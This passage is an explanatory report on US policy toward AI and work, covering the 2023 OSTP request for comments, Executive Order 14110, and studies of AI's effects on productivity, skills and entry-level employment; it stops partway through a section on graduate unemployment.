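# Raising worker productivity with AI while protecting workers and preparing for job losses

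## What the White House asked about AI and work in 2023

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that does tasks for which people normally need language or judgment, such as answering a customer's question, summarizing a contract or writing computer code. Much paid work consists of such tasks, so AI can change how much a worker produces in an hour (productivity), how employers hire, monitor and pay people, and how many people they need. Government policy on AI and work aims to raise productivity without making jobs worse, and to help people who lose their jobs as a result.

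In May 2023, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the president, put these matters to the public in a notice of 29 questions, *Request for Information; National Priorities for Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Comments were due by July 7, 2023, six weeks after the notice appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. Anyone could answer any number of the questions, in up to ten pages. OSTP wanted the answers for a National AI Strategy that President Joe Biden's administration was developing. The news site Axios reported that the strategy would combine the public's comments with the administration's own projects. The White House also planned a session on the day of the announcement to hear from workers whose employers used automated tools to monitor and evaluate them.

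### Questions 17 to 23

OSTP put seven of the questions under the heading "Promoting economic growth and good jobs". Four are about the economy at large: the main benefits of AI and how to capture them (17), policies and standards that would promote growth and job creation (19), effects on workers in other countries (21), and competition among sellers of advanced AI (23). The other three are directly about American workers.

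- In question 18, OSTP asked how the country could use AI to improve workers' "productivity and capabilities" while limiting the harm to them.
- In question 20, it asked about harms and trade-offs, and how to "promote quality of jobs, protect workers, and prepare for labor market disruptions".
- In question 22, it asked what new jobs AI would create, how Americans from all backgrounds and regions could have careers in AI, and how to prepare workers for jobs "augmented or affected by AI".

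OSTP's questions mix three aims. The first is to make workers more productive and capable. The second is to protect job quality, which covers pay, safety, hours, autonomy, security and a say at work. The third is to prepare for disruption, especially displacement, when a worker loses a job because the employer no longer needs them to do the work. Question 18 combines productivity with protection, question 20 combines protection with preparation, and question 22 combines careers for AI specialists with preparation for everyone else.

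A policy can raise productivity, protect workers or prepare for job losses without achieving the other two. A call center might get more answers per hour out of its staff by timing every pause, which would raise productivity but make the jobs worse. It might treat its remaining staff very well after laying off a third of them. A good retraining program would help the people it laid off but wouldn't improve the pay or hours of those who stayed. OSTP did not define productivity or job quality in the notice, or name a measure for judging whether the country had succeeded.

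### Three answers

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023), which lobbies for business, was the most optimistic of three organizations whose answers show the range of opinion. In response to question 18, it wrote that equipment could alert employees to dangers on the job and that AI could help workers learn faster and get promoted sooner. It did not answer question 20; its letter goes from question 19 to question 22. Under question 22, it relayed the advice of a commission it had convened the year before, including a proposal to use community colleges and vocational schools to train people for jobs alongside AI systems. Such training is reasonable help for people who can move into those jobs, but the proposal does not address what displaced workers would live on in the meantime or what would happen if there were too few such jobs.

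Shahi and Conner (2023), writing for the Center for American Progress, a progressive think tank, pointed to the government's inadequate response when trade destroyed jobs in particular places, and asked for a plan before the same thing happened with AI. Their boldest proposal was a job guarantee for displaced workers, broadly a public promise of work for people who cannot find it. They did not specify its cost, wage or design. Their more modest options were unemployment insurance that covers more people, pays more and lasts longer, or a program for workers who lose jobs to technology, modeled on Trade Adjustment Assistance, the federal scheme for workers who lose jobs to imports.

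In its *Response to the White House OSTP Request for Information* (2023), the nonprofit research institute Data & Society proposed that the government require human oversight wherever AI affects people's rights, opportunities or access to services. For example, call centers would need human staff for any decision about benefits. Data & Society argued that such a rule would both protect the public and limit job losses. The rule would give up some of the productivity gain, because the agency would pay for staff even where the software could work without them. It would also reach only a small part of the labor market. Data & Society also expected AI to do a worse job than people in many cases. That argument weakens as AI improves, though there are other reasons to let someone who has lost a benefit talk to a person.

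The disagreement is largely about who should adjust. The Chamber wanted workers to do most of the adjusting, through training. Shahi and Conner wanted the government to carry more of the cost, and Data & Society wanted limits on how organizations use AI. None of the three estimated how many jobs AI would displace, so it is hard to judge from their submissions whether any of the remedies is the right size.

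### The missing strategy and the executive order

OSTP seems never to have published the National AI Strategy. Shahi and Conner had urged it to finish the strategy by the end of 2023, and the president to issue an executive order, a binding instruction to federal agencies, immediately rather than wait for the strategy. On October 10, 2023, in *Navigating the AI Landscape*, the law firm Crowell & Moring described the administration's ongoing efforts to develop a strategy and said it expected an executive order. Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30. This timing does not show that the public comments influenced the order.

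It was a large document. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, put the number of requirements for agencies at over 100. Near the beginning of the White House's *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden set out a policy on workers: employers should not deploy AI in ways that undermine rights, worsen job quality, encourage undue surveillance or cause harmful disruption, and workers should have "a seat at the table", including through collective bargaining. The instructions that went with this policy are mostly in section 6 of the order, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). Biden gave officials these jobs:

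- The chair of the Council of Economic Advisers had 180 days to report on the labor-market effects of AI.
- The secretary of labor had 180 days to report on how well agencies could support displaced workers. The report had to cover unemployment insurance and federal job-training programs, and to list options for more support, including new legislation.
- The secretary of labor also had 180 days to publish principles and best practices for employers, the origin of the Labor Department principles of May 2024.
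- With no deadline, the secretary was to issue guidance that employers who use AI to monitor or assist workers must still pay them for all the hours they work.
- The director of the National Science Foundation was to give priority to AI education and workforce development within existing programs.

In section 7, Biden separately gave the secretary of labor a year to publish guidance for federal contractors on avoiding discrimination when they hire with AI. In the same section, he told the secretary of agriculture to issue guidance to state and local benefits offices on when applicants could appeal to a human reviewer and get "other customer support from a human being". This instruction is close to the Data & Society proposal, but its stated purpose was fair access to benefits, and it doesn't mention saving jobs.

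The news outlet Vice, in *AI Companies Building Most Powerful Models Must Inform Feds*, found "little in the way of concrete protections for workers facing job losses" in the order. The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank that studies the economy from workers' perspective, was more favorable. Its *Protecting and empowering workers in an age of artificial intelligence* called the order the most significant government action on AI safety, security and trust anywhere at the time, and described the resulting principles for employers as a roadmap. Vice was right about section 6, which gave displaced workers no money and private employers no new duties. Even the guidance on pay was only to restate existing law. But a president cannot change unemployment insurance rules by executive order, which is presumably why Biden asked for legislative options. Section 6 mostly covers job quality and preparation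 for disruption, with very little on making workers more productive.

President Donald Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, the day he took office. He canceled it along with 77 other orders and memoranda in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). This did not automatically withdraw everything agencies had produced under the canceled orders, but Trump told two of his policy directors to review the agencies' actions and rescind, replace or amend them as appropriate. OSTP (2025), by then working for the new administration, said that Order 14110 had held back innovation through "burdensome government requirements" on private AI development and deployment. That complaint hardly applies to section 6, whether or not it is fair to the rest of the order.

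OSTP gave this explanation when it asked the public for comments again, this time for an AI Action Plan. The House Science Committee called the finished plan Trump's AI strategy in its charter for a January 2026 hearing, *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). So the United States got its national AI strategy under a different president, after a separate request for comments.

### How AI changes a job

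Whether the three aims conflict depends partly on what AI does within a job. A customer-support agent at a phone company, for example, reads the customer's message, looks up the account, finds the rule that applies, writes a reply, calms customers who are angry, decides whether to make an exception, and writes a note for the file. AI may be good at some of these tasks and bad at others, so it makes sense to look at the tasks before drawing conclusions about the whole job.

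AI exposure is an estimate of how much of an occupation's work current AI could do or speed up. Suppose a customer service agent has seven tasks and works 40 hours a week, spending 12 hours writing replies, 8 finding rules and 6 writing notes. If AI could do or speed up only those three tasks, it could affect 26 of the 40 hours, so the job's exposure would be 65%. Counting tasks instead of hours would give three out of seven, or 43%. Neither number is a forecast of job losses, because the company may not buy the software, customers may refuse to deal with it, or the agents may keep their jobs and answer more people.

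Exposure also does not distinguish between automating and complementary uses of AI. In an automating use, AI does a task in place of a worker, as when a chatbot resets a password without a support agent seeing the request. In a complementary use, AI helps a worker do the task. For example, the software drafts a reply, which the agent corrects and sends. The same AI model can serve both uses, and the boundary between them is not sharp, since an agent who sends every draft unread adds little.

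A company can cut staff whether it uses AI to complement workers or to automate their tasks. Steering AI to "complement not replace workers", as Shahi and Conner wanted the government to do, would therefore not guarantee that workers keep their jobs. If 100 agents each handle 10 conversations an hour, they handle 1,000 in all. If a complementary drafting tool raises this to 12.5 each, 80 agents can handle the same 1,000 conversations. All 100 keep their jobs only if the number of conversations grows to 1,250 an hour.

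Whether it grows that much depends on how strongly demand responds when costs fall. Economists measure this with the price elasticity of demand, roughly the percentage by which purchases rise when the price falls by 1%. Assume for simplicity that wages are the only cost, that they stay the same, and that the company passes the whole saving on to its customers. The price of a conversation then falls by 20%. If output per worker rises by a factor *A* and the elasticity is a constant *e*, employment changes by a factor of *A* to the power (*e* − 1). With *A* = 1.25, this gives:

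| Elasticity of demand | Conversations an hour | Agents needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1,000 | 80 |
| 0.5 | 1,118 | 89 |
| 1 | 1,250 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 1,398 | 112 |

So the same gain in productivity can remove 20 jobs or add 12. In this simple case, the number of jobs grows only if the elasticity of demand is above 1. Real cases are usually less favorable to employment. If wages make up only 60% of the cost of a conversation, the price falls by 12% instead of 20%, and the elasticity has to be about 1.75 before the company needs as many agents as before. If the company keeps the saving as profit, the price does not fall. Customers also rarely buy support on its own, so "demand" here is a vaguer idea, such as whether the company decides to answer the phone at night once that becomes cheaper. But customers who pay less for their phone service may spend the difference on something else and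 create jobs there, though not necessarily jobs that a former support agent can get.

Whether AI automates agents' work or complements it does affect what happens when demand grows. More conversations mean more work for agents if they have to check every reply, but once a chatbot handles billing questions alone, those questions can double without the company hiring anyone. A test in which agents work 25% faster with AI therefore doesn't show the effect on employment, because it measures *A* and not *e*.

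## How AI changes workers' productivity and skills

In question 18, OSTP asked about workers' productivity and capabilities. Researchers have run experiments on both, usually on a single task such as answering a customer or fixing a bug. Employers care about whole jobs and governments care about the whole economy, where gains tend to be smaller than on single tasks.

Part of the shrinkage is arithmetic. Suppose a worker uses AI on tasks that take up a share *s* of working time, and AI saves a fraction *g* of that time. Work that used to take an hour now takes 1 − *s·g* hours, so output per hour rises by 1/(1 − *s·g*) − 1.

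A hypothetical worker spends 30% of working time on tasks that AI can help with (*s* = 0.3), and AI cuts the time those tasks take by 40% (*g* = 0.4). Output per hour on those tasks rises by 67%, but across the whole job the worker saves 12% of working time and produces about 14% more. Someone also has to check the AI's work. If checking takes 5% of total working time, the net saving falls to 7% and the output gain to about 7.5%. If it takes 12%, there is no gain. Even if AI did these tasks instantly, the worker would produce only 43% more, because the other 70% of the job would take as long as before.

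The formula assumes that workers use the time they save to do more of the same mix of work. They may not be able to if the next step depends on somebody else.

### Customer support

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied a software company that gave its support agents an AI assistant for live chats. The assistant suggested replies that agents could send, edit or ignore, so this was a complementary use of AI. The company introduced it gradually, and the study compared agents who had it with those still waiting. This design is weaker than a randomized trial because the company decided who went first, but the study covered thousands of people doing their ordinary work.

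In the 2023 version of the study, which covered 5,179 agents, those with the assistant resolved about 14% more issues per hour (15% in the published version). The gain was 34% for new and less skilled agents and close to zero for the most experienced and skilled. The economists think the software spread the best agents' habits to the others, which would explain why the best agents gained so little. *Empowering Business Transformation* (2023), a review of early research, also lists happier customers and lower staff turnover among the study's results.

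The assistant used a version of GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, and most of the agents who used it got access in late 2020 and early 2021, well before ChatGPT existed. Current models are far better and can also handle many requests from start to finish, which automates the work instead of helping agents do it. If a chatbot takes the easy requests, agents are left with the hard ones, and each agent could resolve fewer issues per hour even though the company as a whole gets more done. The 14% is a good estimate for the older tool, but it may not apply to the tools companies would buy today.

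A newer experiment suggests that the result does not hold everywhere, even for assistants. In *Generative AI in Action* (2026), a field experiment in customer service at the Chinese company Alibaba, AI improved agents' exchanges with customers but not the outcomes of the customers' problems. AI also disrupted top performers' work.

### Programming

Programmers leave a detailed record of their work, so researchers can count their output in several ways. A programmer saves a set of related changes as a commit. One or more commits go into a pull request, a proposal to add the changes to the shared code. A colleague normally reviews the pull request before the team merges it. Eventually the team publishes a release, a version that people can install.

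*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems. Sixteen developers did 246 tasks in mature projects on which they had worked for five years on average, and the researchers randomly chose the tasks for which they could use AI. The developers mostly used Cursor, a code editor, with the models Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. The sample is small, but the difference between their estimates and the measured times is a reason to be cautious about any figure based on people's own impressions.

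METR started a second experiment in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new ones. This time, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI and the new ones 4% less, though both confidence intervals include zero. METR (2026) called these data unreliable, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to do half of their work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably put some people off. METR thinks the true speedup is larger than it measured, which seems right, but the experiment cannot show how much larger.

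*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses records on 802 developers at a mid-sized software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer told its engineers to use AI to double the number of merged pull requests per person within a year. Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

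AI probably did not cause all of this. When He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after starting to use AI, and removed changes that affected everyone in the same month, the factor fell to 1.46, their main estimate. About 12% came as soon as a developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use. But the developers chose when to start and how much to use the tools. Two methods that compare developers only with colleagues who had not started yet put the average effect of starting at about 14% and 18%, neither clearly different from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows over time.

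The developers do not seem to have split their work into smaller pieces to reach their pull request target, since the median pull request grew from 35 changed lines to 61. They did work more days, 15.2 a month instead of 14.1, and up to a fifth of the increase in pull requests came from the extra days rather than from higher productivity.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured AI's effect at several stages between typing code and publishing software. They used data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, and matched each one who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. The tools came in three generations: autocomplete, agents that write code alongside the developer, and agents that work on their own. Autocomplete alone raised commits by 40%, the first two generations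 together by 140%, and all three by 180%. The table shows how the combined effect of all three shrinks at later stages.

| What the researchers counted | Output relative to no AI tools |
| --- | --- |
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases | 1.3 times |

The economists also checked four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. New apps had become more common overall, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not increased in any of the four. The data do not show whether this is because many of the additional apps are poor or because people need time to find them.

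They explain the shrinkage by arguing that each stage combines the previous stage's output with human work, and that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. They estimate the elasticity of substitution between the two at 0.25, where 0 would mean that extra code is worthless without extra human work. In a simplified version, let *X* be the material from the previous stage and *H* the human work, both starting at 1 and counting equally. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is (½*X*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³) to the power −1/3. If *H* stays the same, doubling *X* raises output by 21%, and increasing *X* without limit raises it by only 26%.

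The three sets of results conflict less than they seem to. The METR trial timed whole tasks, including time spent correcting the AI's code, in old projects that the developers knew very well. In code repositories created since 2022, He and colleagues found a 44% gain, but in older ones they found only a 12% gain, which could be due to chance. The tools also improved a lot between early 2025 and April 2026. METR assigned AI use at random, whereas developers in the other two studies chose when to take it up. Someone about to start a big project may be more likely to try a new tool, and would have written more code anyway.

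Of these measures, releases come closest to what an economist would call output. They are still rough, because a release can contain one small fix or a year's work, and Demirer and colleagues could not observe software that companies build for internal use.

### Review as a bottleneck

At the company He and colleagues studied, the number of pull requests rose to 3.1 times its earlier level while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests that a human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. Human reviewers also became less thorough. They left written comments on about 21% of pull requests, down from 39%, and approved about half without comment.

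In terms of the formula, the company kept its gain by not letting checking time grow as fast as the amount of code. Whether that was wise depends on the quality of the code. The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is somewhat reassuring, but this measure misses security holes and code that will be hard to maintain. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, reports less encouraging data from Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering work. The data, from May 2026, cover 22,000 developers. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had all risen several times faster. Faros has a commercial interest in such problems, and its customers may not be typical, but one company's steady reversal rate is not enough to dismiss the Faros figures.

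Productivity figures leave out the cost of the tools. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on Claude Code rose from $42 per developer per month in July 2025 to $856 in April 2026, by which time Claude Code was the company's main AI coding tool.

### What workers learn

To find out whether AI has made people more capable, researchers have to test them without it. Shen and Tamkin, researchers working with Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, did this in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026). They asked 52 mostly junior programmers to complete two exercises using a library, a package of ready-made code, that was new to them. Half, chosen at random, could use an AI assistant. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%. The AI group finished the exercises only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance.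 The gap in scores was largest on questions about finding errors, a skill people need to check AI's code.

Scores seemed to depend a great deal on how people used the assistant. Those who let it write everything, or kept asking it to fix their errors, mostly scored below 40%. Those who asked it to explain the code, or asked about concepts and wrote the code themselves, scored 65% or more on average. Shen told Scientific American that the goal "shouldn't be to use AI to avoid cognitive effort". The advice is sensible, but this part of the evidence is weak because each group had only a few people. They also chose their own approach, so the ones who asked for explanations may simply have been keener to learn.

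*Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2025), by Bastani and colleagues, reports a randomized experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. The students practiced mathematics with an ordinary chatbot, with a version that gave hints instead of answers, or without AI. Compared with practice without AI, scores were 48% higher with the ordinary chatbot and 127% higher with the hints. In an exam without AI, students who had used the ordinary chatbot did 17% worse than those who had practiced without AI, while students who had used the hints did about as well. The hints prevented the harm, but the improvement in practice did not carry over to the exam. Workers may behave differently from teenagers in mathematics lessons.

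The customer-support study had more encouraging results. During outages, agents who had been using the assistant still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. Perhaps they learned more because they read each suggestion and decided whether to send it, while a programmer can paste in code without reading it.

The studies suggest that AI can help workers build skills if they keep doing the thinking, but often doesn't if it lets them skip that thinking. None of the studies followed people long enough to show the effects over a career. Beginners are most at risk of not building skills, and they also have the most to lose if employers offer fewer jobs where they can learn.

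### Firms and the national figures

When AI makes only some of a firm's workers more productive, the average gain across the firm is smaller than the gain for those workers. If 40% of a firm's workers each produce 7.5% more and the rest produce the same as before, the firm's output rises by 3%. A 40% share is plausible. In a national survey, Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, found generative AI in use across many occupations and tasks, but by fewer than half of the workers in most of them.

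*Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. Although 69% of the firms used AI, nine in ten executives reported no effect on productivity over the previous three years. They expected an average gain of 1.4% over the next three. The executives themselves used AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week. Even if each of those hours saved another hour of work, the productivity gain in a 40-hour week would be just under 4%.

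American finance chiefs were more positive in a survey that began in November 2025. The Atlanta Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace* (2026) reports that most firms had invested in AI in 2025. Executives reported an average productivity gain from AI of 1.8% that year and expected 3.0% in 2026, according to the survey's *AI Survey Appendix*. The median firm planned to spend only $35,000 on AI in 2026.

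These answers are hard to reconcile with those Yotzov and colleagues got. If nine in ten firms had gained nothing, the remaining tenth would have needed to gain 18% for the average to be 1.8%. The surveys covered different firms and periods, and executives are probably guessing to some extent, as the METR developers were. Baslandze, McClure and colleagues, who analyzed the finance chiefs' answers, describe a "productivity paradox" and think this is probably because revenue arrives late. Firms may also be slow to reorganize. In November 2026, executives told Peck that most companies had not worked out what to do after giving their workers AI tools (*AI's anti-change agents*, 2026).

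US nonfarm business productivity, as measured by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026). Manufacturing productivity grew at only 0.3%. The Bureau's *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent* reports growth of 2.1% over the full year. For the previous quarter, its *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives preliminary growth of 1.4% at an annual rate and 2.2% over the year.

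The productivity statistics don't show whether AI caused the strong third quarter. Factories, where chatbots are less useful, did much worse, which is consistent with an effect from AI, but the data don't record who used it, and quarterly growth varies for many reasons. Executives told Yotzov and colleagues that they expected a gain from AI of 1.4% over three years, or less than half a percentage point a year. By comparison, the annual rate of productivity growth rose by more than two points between the second and third quarters of 2026. The figures also change after publication. The Bureau of Labor Statistics raised its growth rate for the third quarter of 2025 to 5.2%, from an earlier estimate of below 5%, after it found that people had worked fewer hours than it had thought.

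Isolating AI's contribution would require an estimate of how productivity would have grown without it. Growth had other causes, and the boom in data centers makes the estimate harder, since investment can raise output per hour even if nobody works differently. Carollo, Crane and colleagues at the Federal Reserve judge in *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (2026) that AI's effect on national productivity has been small so far and that the recent pickup probably has causes older than generative AI. They completed most of their analysis in June 2026, before the strong third quarter.

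## Whether AI is reducing entry-level jobs

In May 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, predicted that AI could eliminate about half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within five years. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2025) cites this prediction as an example of the fear that AI is replacing young workers. Amodei also thought unemployment could reach 10% to 20%, according to *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026). *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) quotes Jensen Huang, who runs the chipmaker Nvidia, as calling talk of AI reducing jobs "complete nonsense" because he thinks AI increases the demand for labor.

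Both men sell AI or the chips it runs on, so neither is neutral. Amodei's five-year prediction runs until 2030, so current data can't prove him right or wrong. Researchers can check whether entry-level jobs have started to disappear and, with more difficulty, whether AI is the reason.

### The payroll study

In the latest version of *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (August 2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues used records from ADP, the largest provider of payroll software in the United States. They included only firms that appear in the records every month from January 2021 to June 2026, so that a firm joining ADP would not be counted as job growth. The sample has between 3.5 and 5 million employees, all full-time. The economists matched job titles to standard occupations, ranked the occupations by AI exposure and divided them into fifths. They then compared employment in each age group with its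 level in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

Between November 2022 and June 2026, employment of early-career workers (aged 22 to 25) fell by about 11% in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three fifths. Early-career employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the rest (0.89/1.10 ≈ 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. Employment of those aged 35 to 49 grew by about 10% in the two most exposed fifths.

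The 19% is a gap between the exposed and less exposed occupations, not a fall in employment. About half of the gap comes from growth in the less exposed occupations, and some of that growth may consist of young people who would otherwise have taken an exposed job. The exposed occupations had about 57% of early-career jobs in November 2022. For every 100 early-career jobs at that time, the 57 in exposed occupations became about 51 and the other 43 became about 47, for a total of 98. If both groups had shrunk at the same rate to reach that total, the exposed group would have had 56 jobs, so its shortfall by this measure is about 9%. Which comparison is better depends on how many young people changed their plans, and payroll records can't show that.

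The gap is still growing. By the same measure it was 15% in July 2025, so early-career employment in exposed occupations lost roughly another 5% relative to the rest in eleven months. To lose half of all jobs in five years at a steady rate, the economy would have to lose about 13% of them a year. Amodei did not say the decline would be steady, and "entry-level white-collar" is not the same category, but so far the pace is much slower than his. (Earlier versions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and 16%. Those came from a different calculation, which adjusted for changes at each firm, so they do not belong in the same series as the 19%.)

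Employers opened this gap by hiring fewer young people, not by dismissing more of them, so most of it is not displacement. Early-career workers left their jobs at a lower rate after 2022, and the rate fell at least as much in highly exposed occupations as in the least exposed ones. Ahn and Carollo (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, found a similar pattern in national surveys. Since the introduction of large language models, the chances of finding a job have fallen more for workers with high AI exposure and adoption than for other workers.

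The declines in early-career employment are also linked to the use of AI to automate tasks. Anthropic publishes data on which tasks people bring to Claude and whether Claude does the task or helps them do it. In occupations where automating use was one standard deviation higher, early-career employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower. Complementary use, where Claude helps with the task, had no clear relationship with early-career employment and a slightly positive one with employment for workers in their forties. The data cover only one company's users, and Claude did the classifying, but the result held when the economists used later releases of the data.

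These findings do not amount to displacement across the economy. Employment in the sample grew by about 6% overall and by 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations. Early-career workers make up less than a tenth of the sample, so a large change in their employment has little effect on the total. Base pay barely differed between more and less exposed occupations.

### Codified and tacit knowledge

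Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that beginners suffer first because most of what a new graduate has to offer is codified knowledge, which people can write down and teach, such as accounting rules or the syntax of a programming language. AI models learn largely from text, so they should be better at replacing this than tacit knowledge, which comes from practice, mentoring and seeing many real cases. Tacit knowledge might help an accountant notice which client's figures need a second look. Brynjolfsson says in OPB's *Many recent grads say AI is making it harder* (2026) that senior workers' knowledge "is not as affected".

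To test this, the economists scored occupations on both kinds of knowledge. Early-career employment grew more slowly where codified knowledge mattered more, and employment of mid-career and senior workers grew faster where tacit knowledge mattered more. The first result is weak because the codified score depends partly on how much formal education an occupation requires, and the relationship is no longer statistically significant once the economists account for the share of workers with degrees. The result for experienced workers holds after the same adjustment.

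The theory could hold even though beginners gained the most from AI in the customer-support study. An employer whose beginners each get more done may need fewer of them, and may prefer to give the same tools to someone who can also spot the errors.

### Other explanations

In a summary of the new version, *No Widespread Displacement* (2026), the economists call their findings "descriptive patterns, not causal estimates". To test several rival explanations, they used a regression to compare early-career employment growth in the most and least exposed fifths of occupations, then added other occupational characteristics one at a time. The table gives the gap in percentage points for two sets of firms. The economists prefer the set that goes back to 2018 because it shows what happened before the pandemic.

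| What the regression accounts for | Firms observed since 2018 | Firms observed since 2021 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing else | −17.9 | −19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −17.8 | −17.4 |
| Remote work | −15.2 | −18.5 |
| Share of workers with degrees | −9.1 | −5.9 |
| All three | −8.0 | −5.1 |

The decline began before ChatGPT, a problem the table does not show. During the pandemic the most exposed occupations gained about 13 points on the least exposed, peaking in mid-2020, and they have lost about 30 points since. Brynjolfsson and colleagues reply that the first 13 points of the fall only undid the pandemic gain. By November 2022 the exposed occupations were back at about their 2018–2019 position, where a simple return to normal would have stopped, but they lost about 17 more points over more than three years. This is a good answer to the idea that a temporary boom was wearing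 off, but it does not single out AI, because any lasting change that hurt young office workers would look the same.

Government records show a similar pattern. Tucker (2026), in *You're (not) Hired*, a Census Bureau working paper, ranked industries within each state by AI exposure and followed workers aged 22 to 24. In the most exposed fifth of industries, their employment fell by 12% over the ten quarters following ChatGPT's release, after statistical adjustments, while it stayed stable in less exposed industries. A drop in hiring explains most of this. Hiring fell immediately after the release, which fits the AI explanation but also casts some doubt on it, because few employers can have reorganized their work around a chatbot within months. Some may have held back on hiring in anticipation. Tucker also found some evidence that trends had already shifted around the start of the pandemic.

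Interest rates began to rise in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and could help explain the relative decline in early-career employment. Brynjolfsson and colleagues credit this objection to the economists who wrote *Looking for the Ladder*, the Economic Innovation Group's critique of their study. Accounting for interest rates hardly changes Brynjolfsson and colleagues' estimate, but their measure of sensitivity to rates comes from before 2020 and mostly reflects goods-producing industries, so it is not a very good test for office jobs. Tucker estimates that interest rates could explain up to a quarter of the relative decline through mid-2025.

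Remote work is a serious alternative explanation for the fall in entry-level hiring. Managers find it harder to train and mentor beginners from a distance, so they may prefer to hire people who need less help. *The Broken Ladder* (Lambert and Schindler, 2026) examined 243 million new hires and 407 million job advertisements in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. Taken separately, high exposure to AI and high exposure to remote work each predicted a fall of about 5 percentage points in the junior share of new hires by 2025. When both were included in the same model, the effect of remote work remained, but the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero. The Daily Upside reports that the Federal Reserve Bank of New York attributes 64% of the rise in young graduates' unemployment since the pandemic to remote work.

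In the payroll data, however, accounting for remote work removes only one to three points of the gap. The gap also appears in occupations that are hard to do from home, including exposed jobs such as bank teller and receptionist. Brynjolfsson and colleagues followed Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could and still found that AI exposure predicted a fall in the junior share of hires. They attribute the disagreement to the data, because Lambert and Schindler used online professional profiles and job advertisements, and identified junior hires by role rather than age.

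It is hard to tell whether AI or remote work is behind the decline, because many of the same jobs are exposed to both. The two explanations may also be connected. The economist David Deming blames remote work for the early part of the decline, but in Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI* he suggests that it also broke junior jobs into routine digital tasks of the kind AI can take over.

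Accounting for education weakens the AI explanation more. Comparing occupations with similar shares of graduates cuts the gap from 18 points to 9 in the preferred set of firms, and to 6 in the other set, where it is no longer statistically significant. With all three factors included, the estimate for the preferred set has a 95% confidence interval from about −19 to +3 points. Graduate jobs may have done badly for another reason, such as students learning less during the pandemic.

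The economists answer that controlling for education may also remove some of the effect of AI, if AI replaces what people learn in college. They also found a gap among occupations where fewer than 30% of workers have degrees, which weakens the idea that the pandemic's effect on students explains everything. But no occupation in the fifth least exposed to AI has more than 35% of workers with degrees, so there are few similar jobs to compare. The economists treat 9 and 18 points as the ends of a range, which seems fair.

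ADP's customers may also not be typical. The American Community Survey, a large government household survey, shows a gap of only 2.2 points between 2022 and 2024, with a confidence interval that includes zero, compared with 13.2 points in the payroll data. In professional, information and financial services, the two sources show similar gaps (21.3 and 23.1 points). They differ most in education, health and public administration, where the survey shows early-career employment growing much faster in the most exposed occupations than in the least exposed. Changes in how the Census Bureau weights respondents may explain part of the difference, since the survey's overall gap rises to 4.7 points without the weights. Even so, the 19% shortfall is much better evidence about white-collar industries than about all young Americans.

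### Graduates without work

If AI were keeping young people from finding any work, unemployment among new graduates should have risen. Fairlie and Wu checked this using the Current Population Survey, the monthly household survey behind the official unemployment rate. They looked at people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were no longer studying. Unemployment in this group is nearly two percentage points higher in summer than in the rest of the year, so they compared June, July and August 2026 with the same months of the previous four years.

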